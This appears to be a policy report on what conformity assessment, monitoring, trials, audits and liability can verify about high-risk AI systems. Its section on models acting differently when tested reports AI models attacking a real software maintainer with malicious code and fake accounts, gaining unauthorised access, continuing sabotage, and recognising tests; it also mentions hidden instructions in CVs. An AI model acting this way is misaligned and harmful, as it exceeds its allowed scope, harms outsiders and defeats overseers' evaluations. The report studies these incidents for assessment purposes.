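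The lender cannot remove these differences without creating others. If it approved 20 per cent of group B's bad risks, as it does in group A, it would approve 150 of them. Only 57 per cent of group B's approved applicants would then repay (200 of 350). The general relationship is

f = t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v,

where b is the share of a group that would repay, t is the share of those people whom the lender approves, v is the share of approved applicants who repay, and f is the share of bad risks whom the lender approves. If t and v are the same for two groups but b differs, f must differ too, unless the model approves no bad risks at all or no good ones.

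When b is nearly the same in both groups, the conflict is small. In the earlier lending example, half of each group would have repaid, so a better model could have satisfied every measure. The lender also has to estimate b without repayment records for the people it refused.

An assessor can check each of these fairness measures. Which one should take priority depends on whether it is worse to refuse good borrowers, give people loans they cannot repay, or lend to one group less often. A bank's customers learn very little from a certificate that describes a model as "fair" without naming the measure.

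### Attackers and users

An assessor can easily repeat known attacks and report how many the system resisted. The assessor cannot use the rule of three to extend that result to new attacks, because attackers do not choose their methods at random. They look for one that works and can then reuse it. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced an automated attack that gets past the safeguards of even the best-defended AI systems. A system that had passed every earlier test could still have been vulnerable to it. Testing against known attacks is still worthwhile because it closes off methods that any amateur can copy.

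The people using a system can also change its failure rate without changing the model. Suppose the triage model gives 1 per cent of patients a dangerously low ranking. At first, nurses examine everyone and correct 80 per cent of these errors, so 0.2 per cent of patients remain at risk. Six months later, the nurses trust the model more and correct only 20 per cent. The share of patients at risk is now 0.8 per cent, four times as high, even though the override button still works.

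A provider can measure some of this beforehand by planting errors among the rankings in a simulation and counting how many the nurses catch. But nurses may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. A very accurate model could also make staff less careful, because they seldom see an error and so have less reason to look for one. An assessor can therefore verify that people are able to intervene, and test whether they do in a trial, but cannot be sure that they still will after months of routine use.

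### General-purpose models inside high-risk systems

Many providers build their products on general-purpose language models from other companies. Suppose a company uses such a model to rank job applicants. A conventional credit scorer might take 30 numbers about each borrower, and a tester can vary each number systematically. The hiring tool reads CVs of any length, layout and wording, so no test set can cover more than a tiny share of the CVs it could receive. An applicant might even hide an instruction in their CV telling the model to rank them first.

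The company can make its tool easier to test by limiting what the model does. The model could extract each applicant's qualifications into a fixed form, and a simple formula could then rank the applicants. An assessor could test the formula thoroughly and concentrate on errors in the extraction. The company would lose some of the flexibility that made the general-purpose model attractive.

The developer holds much of the information that would explain the model's behaviour. The hiring company may not know how the developer trained the model to follow instructions, or whether the training data included the CVs in its test set. If it did, the model could do better on the test than it will on new applicants. The Act requires the two companies to agree on information and access, which should help, but even a well-informed outsider may be unable to explain why a model behaves as it does. UK AISI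 recently investigated a model from the AI company Anthropic, with access to the model's full written reasoning and in close contact with the company. The institute still lacked the information about training it needed to explain the model's behaviour with confidence.

### Models that act differently when tested

That investigation followed an accident during a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. UK AISI had asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but had left internet access on. The model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were also off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts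 to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It had treated the maintainer as part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that nobody was harmed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at the institute without an internet connection. They had Mythos 5 resume the task from its own summary of its work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

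Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question. A model's answers about what is acceptable are therefore poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. An assessor learns more by giving a hiring tool matched CVs from older and younger applicants than by asking it whether it would reject someone because of their age.

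The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate varied widely between versions. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it was 8 per cent for Opus 4.8, 60 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.3 per cent for the later Mythos 5.1.

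A result for one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next. If the hiring company's supplier replaces its model, the 3,000 clean tests of the old one no longer count. Repeating 300 of them on the new model would give a bound of 1 per cent, ten times as high as before. A model can also pass for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles and seldom mentioned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable successor might overcome those obstacles.

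The improvement in Anthropic's later models is hard to interpret because they raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The later models may have become safer, or better at recognising tests, or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked on the assumption that nobody could be hurt.

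If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise are evidence of how it will behave in use. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 tests. If it passes all of the other 300, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent, not the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 unrecognised tests would give. In practice, the assessor doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognised. Reading the model's reasoning gives at best a minimum for that share, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Researchers who examined the internal workings of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found such unwritten suspicion in about 29 per cent of transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

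Testers can make it harder for models to recognise a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that models could not reliably tell from real use. Tests based on real work, such as past job applications with the names changed, should also be harder to recognise than invented ones. But newer models may recognise scenarios that fooled older ones. In other tests, UK AISI found that the model Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way 7 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution about such results because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

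Testers can be wrong about whether a test is only a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A model that behaves worse when it believes it is in a simulation can therefore do damage outside the test.

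Most of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises with the models' safeguards switched off, and none of it shows that a hiring tool would misbehave. It also has little bearing on a conventional credit scorer or tumour detector, which gives the same output for the same input whether or not anyone is testing it. The concern is greatest for systems that use a general-purpose model to do long tasks with little supervision.

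### Which claims an assessor can verify before use

| Claim | Before use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The required logs, documents and procedures exist | Verifiable | The assessor can inspect them |
| The provider's data came from the stated sources | Verifiable | The assessor can trace a sample, if the sources kept records |
| This version is 95% accurate on this test set | Verifiable | A second person can repeat the test |
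| The system resists a list of known attacks | Verifiable | The assessor can try each one |
| A person can override the system | Verifiable | The assessor can do it under realistic time pressure |
| The model works equally well for every group | Partly verifiable | Small groups give loose bounds, and some groups have no labels |
| It fails in less than 0.1% of uses | Partly verifiable | About 3,000 clean tests can support this, if they resemble actual use |
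| Its accuracy is "appropriate" | Partly verifiable | The figure is measurable, but the Act sets no minimum |
| It is fair | Partly verifiable | Each measure is testable, but they can conflict |
| Staff will catch its mistakes | Partly verifiable | A trial can measure this at first, but habits change |
| It fails less than once in a million uses | Rarely verifiable | This takes about three million clean tests |
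| It will resist attacks that nobody has invented | Not verifiable | There is nothing to test yet |
| It will behave the same after an update | Not verifiable | The new version needs its own tests |
| A model that can recognise tests will behave the same in use | Not verifiable | Good results may reflect recognition of the test |

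## What catches the harm that an assessment missed?

Before a system goes on sale, an assessor cannot verify how it will behave after an update or whether nurses will still question its rankings a year later. Someone has to check both while the system is in use. Researchers can run trials, providers can monitor their own systems, outsiders can test them, and injured people can sue. These methods catch different faults, and some take years longer than others.

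### Trials that measure outcomes

A trial can reveal a harm that no rule mentions, because researchers count illnesses or deaths instead of breaches of requirements. It also tests the system together with the people who use it. Trials are therefore a good remedy for missing and untested requirements, but they are slow and expensive.

In the largest trial of AI in cancer screening, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual practice in Europe. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.

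Researchers checked early on whether the AI was making cancer screening worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 participants, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but there was no sign that detection had declined.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

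| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers and raised about as many false alarms. An earlier analysis showed that they also did 44 per cent less reading. The evidence that AI reduces interval cancers is weaker. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. ecancer nevertheless reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent. The researchers set out to test whether the rate was more than 20 per cent higher with AI, and narrowly ruled that out.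 They would have needed more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a 12 per cent reduction.

The share of cancers found at screening rose significantly, but mostly because screening found more cancers, not because fewer appeared later. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its share would still have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4 per cent. Finding more cancers helps women only if those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. In its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a benefit likely because most of the additional cancers were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should show whether the panel is right.

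The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Nobody recorded the women's race or ethnicity, so the researchers could not have found an error like the pulse oximeter's. The results also apply to only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. Its maker released version 2.1 for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the full results came out.

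### Testing an update before its release

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions of Transpara on 117,709 old mammograms from Norway. Radiologists had found 737 cancers in these screenings. The old version gave its highest risk score to 642 of them, and the new version gave it to 689. Of the 200 interval cancers, the old version gave 90 the highest score and the new version gave it to 89, but the new version had raised 23 to that score and moved 24 others below it.

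The new version is better on average but worse for some patients. It also gave the highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily (963 of 3,071, up from 774). The study cannot show how many cancers radiologists would find with either version, because they read these mammograms without AI.

The FDA has a procedure for updates like this. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The maker describes the changes it intends, the data and tests it will use to check each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release an update that passes those tests without a new application. An update that fails, or that goes beyond the plan, needs a fix or a separate review.

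Such a plan deals with a later change before it reaches patients, but its value depends on the tests it requires. Transpara 2.1 would pass under a plan that required only higher overall accuracy. A plan that also limited how many known cancers could lose their high score might make the company examine those 24 cases before release. No plan covers a change that nobody intended, such as new kinds of patients or less attentive staff.

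Under the AI Act, no outsider has to approve the tests that the provider of a credit model sets for its own planned updates.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider's monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation, describes how it will do this. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for these plans, but the European Union made the template voluntary in its 2026 amendments. The Commission must publish the template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for credit scoring begin to apply.

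Monitoring is the Act's main protection against later changes, and it can also expose an untested requirement. But it relies on data that providers often lack. The provider of the triage model can record every ranking, but it won't know that a low-ranked patient died unless the hospital reports the death.

The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, the deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The deadline is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement, such as the same unlawful practice in three or more member states. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must investigate the incident, but until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system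 in a way that could hide the cause.

These deadlines start only when someone notices the incident. A rejected borrower sees only one refusal and a bank sees only its own customers, so the provider may be the only one able to see a pattern across several banks.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a significant drop in accuracy as a malfunction and gives a loan refusal based on a wrong credit score as an example of indirect harm. However, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights "on a large scale". This threshold would spare authorities thousands of reports about single refusals, but the draft does not specify how many refusals make a large scale, and a provider that never counts its refusals will not know whether it has a breach to report.

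The draft also leaves out incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. If nurses stop checking the triage model's rankings and a patient dies, the provider could argue that the nurses' inattention was unexpected, though an authority might reply that it was foreseeable.

Another weakness is that reports will go to different places. Under Article 73, providers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already covers injuries. Companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, including many in finance, also report only rights breaches. To spot a fault in software used in several sectors, someone would have to combine reports made under different laws.

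Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, incident reporting for high-risk systems becomes compulsory at the same time as the EU AI Act's other high-risk rules. Those rules have not yet taken effect, so there is no evidence of how well reporting works. The FDA's adverse-event database suggests that reports will be useful for spotting faults but not for calculating how often they occur.

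### Researchers and outside auditors

Outsiders are the best protection against false evidence because they can check what a company says about itself. They can also test things the original assessor did not test.

Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has allowed researchers to apply for internal data from the largest online platforms. They apply to a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

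A researcher could use this procedure to study a random sample of the posts that a platform removed and estimate how many removals were mistakes. But researchers choose their own subjects, so a particular risk may go unexamined. Platforms can also be uncooperative. In December 2025, the Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which the same law grants as a right separate from this procedure.

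The AI Act gives researchers no right to data on credit scoring or triage. National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain a provider's documentation, but under the 2026 amendments they must request it through the market surveillance authority.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. At the first, which the paper considers the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety. The third and fourth levels, which are not yet feasible, require auditors to take progressively less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any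 significant deception by the company.

A reader who knows the level can tell how much of an audit relies on what the company said, which readers can't learn from the overall opinions under the Digital Services Act. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a conclusion about a changing system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment supports that last idea, but nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal.

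Companies that show outside assessors confidential information usually do so under individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Standards for this work are still at an early stage, and the companies can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results.

### Product liability

When every check has failed, an injured person can still sue. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

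The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider a system's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that controls its software's updates cannot escape liability by showing that the product was safe when first sold.

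The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. With AI, most of the evidence is in the manufacturer's files. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

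Some cases remain too technical to prove even after disclosure. If proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In Texas, Erin Ralph failed to get permission to question Acclarent about TruDi before suing. A European patient in a similar position could seek the company's test results during the case, and the patient's case would be stronger if the company withheld them.

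A manufacturer that meets every safety requirement can still be liable for a defective product, although breaching a requirement helps the claimant. Courts consider compliance when deciding what safety people could expect, but it is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect, so that the manufacturer could not have obeyed the law and avoided it. If the slow triage model passes its assessment and a patient deteriorates in the queue, the provider cannot win just by producing its certificate. This gives companies a reason to fix dangers that no rule covers, which makes liability one of the few remedies for a missing requirement.

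The manufacturer has another defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. A company might use it for a model whose failures no known test would have revealed.

The directive's largest gap is that it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Discrimination and purely financial loss are not covered, so a creditworthy person who is refused a loan cannot claim under the directive. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made other claims about AI easier to prove. Rejected applicants must rely on discrimination law, data protection law and national rules.

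Lawsuits also come late, and only from people who know that something went wrong. A woman whose cancer the software missed may never learn how it scored her mammogram.

### Supervised trials in regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, credits the idea to Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials of medicines. Britain's financial regulator was the first to use one, in 2016. Every EU member state must have an AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other member states. The company and the regulator agree on a plan, which can include tests in real conditions.

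A sandbox could catch a missing requirement before anyone is harmed. If the triage provider tried its model in two emergency departments, the regulator could see the queue grow while nurses entered data, even though no rule limits how long data entry takes. The 2026 amendments also let makers of medical devices and several other regulated products run real-world tests outside a sandbox. Previously, such tests were possible only for the uses listed in the Act.

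Companies do not have to join a sandbox, and Ahern doubts that many will want to. A sandbox cannot relax the Act's rules. Authorities presume that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, but not because it has completed a sandbox. Companies may also worry about showing confidential information to a regulator, and those with the weakest systems have the most reason to stay away.

There is little research on whether sandboxes work. Some studies link them to more investment in financial technology, but that does not show that customers were better protected. Sandboxes also take a lot of a regulator's time and help only the few companies it admits. Because the trial ends before the product goes on sale, it cannot catch later changes.

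### A credit model that fails in one region

Suppose a company sells a credit model to ten banks of equal size in one country. The model has passed its conformity assessment and carries the CE mark. The banks receive 200,000 applications a year, half of them from people who would repay. The model approves 90 per cent of those people and 10 per cent of the others, so it approves half of all applicants.

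In March 2028 the company updates the model. In one region, which accounts for 4 per cent of applications, the model now approves only 70 per cent of the people who would repay. The region's approval rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and the banks wrongly refuse another 800 people a year. Whether anyone notices depends on which figures they look at.

| Monthly figures | Applications | Approvals before | Approvals after | Typical chance variation |
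|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank, in the region | 67 | 33 | 27 | ±4 |
| All banks, whole country | 16,667 | 8,333 | 8,267 | ±65 |
| All banks, in the region | 667 | 333 | 267 | ±13 |

A drop in one bank's regional figures could easily be chance, and the national total barely moves. Only someone who combines all ten banks' figures and separates them by region will see a clear drop in the first month. The provider is best placed to do this, if the banks have agreed to share the data.

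The refusals behind the drop could be correct, because the region's applicants might have become riskier. To find out, the provider can run the old and new versions on the same applications. If only the new version refuses so many people, the update caused the drop. The provider could have run this comparison with little effort before releasing the update.

| Means | When it would detect the errors | Who has to act |
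|---|---|---|
| Comparison of both versions on past applications | Before release, if the results are split by region | The provider |
| Trial in which some applicants get the old version | Within weeks, if it includes enough people from the region | The provider and the banks |
| Provider's monitoring | After about a month | The provider |
| One bank's monitoring | After three or four months | The bank, which must tell the provider |
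| Outside audit | At the next audit, if the provider has agreed to one | The provider |
| Researchers' access to data | Probably never, as they have no right to these data | Nobody |
| Lawsuit | After years, and not under the Product Liability Directive | Rejected applicants |
| Sandbox | Never, because it ended before the update | Nobody |

If most of the region's residents belong to an ethnic minority, the case resembles an example in the European Commission's draft guidance, in which a model uses postcodes and systematically rejects people from minority neighbourhoods. If the provider discovers the pattern on day 30, it must report it by day 45, and the authority must act by day 52. If a bank discovers it first, the bank has 24 hours under the draft to tell the provider. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the bank takes over the provider's reporting duties.

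If the region is simply rural, the refusals may not breach any law that protects fundamental rights. The provider would still have to correct a model that no longer met the Act's accuracy requirement, but it might not have to report the 800 refusals to anyone.

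## Would stricter assessment be worth its cost?

A company can quickly run the old and new versions of a credit model on the same past applications, and hardly anyone would object to a rule requiring this comparison. Other checks can delay a product for months or use up much of a small company's budget. Estimates of these delays and expenses are much easier to find than estimates of the harm the checks prevent, so people who argue about stricter assessment often lack figures for its benefits.

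### What strict checks can cost

Stricter assessment can harm patients by delaying a useful system. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than radiologists working without it. If a stricter assessment kept such software out of a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, radiologists would miss about 140 more cancers for each year of delay. Doctors would find some of these in time anyway, and others might never have caused harm, but some of the women would probably be worse off. Regulators would not receive incident reports about these women, because no device would have failed.

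The AI Act also adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of a high-risk system already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules, according to a European Commission estimate reported in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). Mills does not explain how the Commission calculated the range, and expects higher costs for systems that no such rules covered before. Because the cost is largely fixed, it is a larger share of a small company's sales. At the top of the range, compliance for one system would take about a tenth of annual sales at a company that sells €400,000 a year, and about a thousandth at one that sells €40 million. Writing documentation also leaves engineers less time to improve the product, including its safety.

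In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that postponing the rules does not fix its main faults, which are in its design. A standard written for every sector may work in healthcare and mean almost nothing in law enforcement. Few notified bodies can assess one product under several EU laws. A start-up that does not know which assessments it needs may still not know when the new deadline arrives. Raposo argues that this uncertainty favours companies with "enough lawyers, money and time", and that it does not protect fundamental rights either, because complex rules lead to inconsistent decisions.

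In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the European Union acknowledges that official delays made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Complaints about complexity also come from outside industry. The Good Lobby (2026), a civic advocacy group, suggests that the amendments may have complicated the rules further.

Raposo gives no cost figures, and one of the missing standards, on quality management, has since taken effect. Her argument also supports clearer rules more than weaker ones. She praises the new ban on AI "nudification" tools because it deals with a specific problem that legislators could demonstrate.

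### Europe's experience with medical devices

The EU adopted stricter certification for medical devices in 2017, after the PIP scandal. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires more clinical evidence from manufacturers and stricter oversight of notified bodies, and it also applies to devices that were already on sale.

The MDR took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. At first, very few notified bodies had permission to certify devices under it, and many manufacturers were unprepared. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies under the MDR by December 2025, and 19 under a companion regulation on diagnostic tests. The EU extended the MDR's transition period in 2023 because it feared that hospitals would run out of critical devices. The period now ends in December 2027 or December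 2028, depending on the device's risk. The EU extended the period for diagnostic tests twice, in some cases to the end of 2029. Some devices can therefore stay on sale under their old certificates for more than ten years after legislators adopted the stricter rules.

The Commission says that manufacturers still cannot predict how long certification will take and that practices differ across the EU. It also warns that excessive requirements may lead companies, especially small ones, to withdraw devices or delay new ones. A count of withdrawn devices would not by itself show how much harm this does, because a manufacturer may withdraw a device that costs too much to certify, sells badly, or lacks good evidence that it works. In the last case, the withdrawal may protect patients.

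Doctors and researchers share some of these concerns. The BioMed Alliance, which represents European medical and research societies, supports the MDR's aims but warns in *Towards an MDR and IVDR that provide high-quality care for patients* (2025) that problems in carrying out the regulation threaten patients' access to devices. The Alliance considers central coordination the most pressing need. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) also lists delays in patients' access among the problems.

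There is much less evidence about patient safety. The Commission's evaluation found that benefits for patients were "materialising" through safer, better-performing devices and more transparency, but often at disproportionate cost. The Commission's summary of this finding includes no estimate of how many injuries the MDR has prevented. Without one, it is hard to judge whether the regulation as a whole costs too much, even if some requirements are clearly excessive for low-risk devices.

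Measuring the effect would be difficult. Comparing injury reports from before and after 2021 would be unreliable, because reporting may have changed too. Researchers could compare devices certified under the new rules with those still on old certificates, but manufacturers chose which devices to submit first and may have started with their best. Neither comparison would include patients harmed because a device never reached them.

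### The proposed revision and medical AI

In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the MDR. According to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), the Commission expects the changes to save €3.3 billion a year, or roughly 2 per cent of the European market for medical technology.

The proposal would also have stopped the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would only have had to take those requirements into account when writing detailed rules under the MDR. In May 2026, Parliament and the member states agreed in separate negotiations on the AI Act to keep medical devices fully within the Act's scope.

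Another part of the proposal could still take some medical AI out of the high-risk category. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* explains that the proposal moves some devices, notably software, into lower risk classes, where notified bodies are less involved. A diagnostic program that moved into a class with no outside assessment would also be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, as most custom-made devices already are. The triage model would still have to meet those requirements because the Act lists emergency triage separately.

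The revision is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December. That day, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that this position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning suggests that the rules for medical AI are not settled.

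### The FDA's looser rules

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software, which helps doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment, and on low-risk wellness products. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), the agency will not enforce its requirements for some prediction software and will not regulate some wearables that monitor the body non-invasively. It also withdrew guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

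The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, said the revised guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) reports that he also said the FDA needed to "adapt with the times" and was developing a new AI framework. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency also promised developers more flexibility and predictability.

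One objection to the FDA's updated guidance documents on general wellness and clinical decision support is that the agency did not ask for public comment first. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes that were more than minor. They also note that neither document specifically mentions AI. Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, while Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the documents are not wholesale revisions.

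The effect on patients may be hard to determine. Companies generally do not have to report injuries to the FDA if it does not regulate their products as medical devices. If injury reports about decision-support software fell after January 2026, the software might have become safer, or its makers might have stopped reporting.

### Who bears the harm

People harmed by a faulty system seldom chose it. A hospital chooses the triage model and a bank chooses the credit scorer, and patients and applicants may not know that software ranked them. The provider pays for extra tests, but most of the harm from skipping them falls on other people, so the provider has a reason to stop testing too early. Lawsuits correct this only partly. A hospital will soon notice if software crashes and can change suppliers, but it may never notice that a model ranks infants badly. The argument for compulsory tests is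 therefore strongest for faults that customers cannot see.

Injuries caused by delaying a useful product should count as much as injuries caused by a faulty one, since patients choose neither. It is not obvious in advance which group of injured patients is larger.

A weak certificate can also do harm by making people trust a system more than they should. In the earlier example, wary nurses corrected most of the triage model's errors, so only 0.2 per cent of patients remained at risk. Suppose the model then receives a CE mark after a superficial assessment that cuts its dangerously low rankings from 1 to 0.8 per cent of patients. If the mark makes the nurses less wary and they correct only half of these errors, 0.4 per cent of patients are at risk, twice as many as before, even though the model has improved.

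These numbers are invented, and real nurses may ignore a CE mark. If the problem does occur, a regulator could strengthen the assessment or, for much less money, require the certificate to state what the assessor tested.

### More documents or more testing

Critics of the regulatory burden mostly object to duplicated files and overlapping procedures, which is compatible with the view of those who defend strict checks mostly because they want to know whether the product works. The triage company could double the length of its risk-management file without learning anything new about how its model performs on infants. If it tested the model on 600 infants instead of 60 and found no errors, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall from about 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

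In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry association MedTech Europe supports keeping the AI Act's safeguards for medical devices, including human oversight and data governance, but wants notified bodies to check them within the existing device assessment. TÜV-Verband proposes less testing and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, instead of lower requirements for everyone. In its *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for more openness about assessment reports and clinical studies. Publishing an existing study costs little compared with running a new one.

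The Commission expects its MDR revision to save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, so companies might get most of the benefit without any reduction in testing. In practice, reforms often cut both paperwork and testing. Moving software into a lower risk class can remove the outside examination along with the forms, and the guidance that the FDA withdrew was about clinical evidence. Some documents are also worth their cost, even if they seem pointless at first. A record of which data a company used to train its model can help an investigator find out why the model fails.

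### When an added test is worthwhile

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to require a trial in two hospitals before anyone can sell a triage model. The trial would cost €200,000 and delay the model by three months. The number of injuries it prevents, on average, is

p × s × h × t − b × d,

where p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, s is the chance that the trial finds it, h is the number of injuries the fault would cause each year, and t is how many years it would otherwise go unnoticed. The delay costs b × d injuries, where b is the number that the model prevents each year compared with the hospitals' current method, and d is the delay in years.

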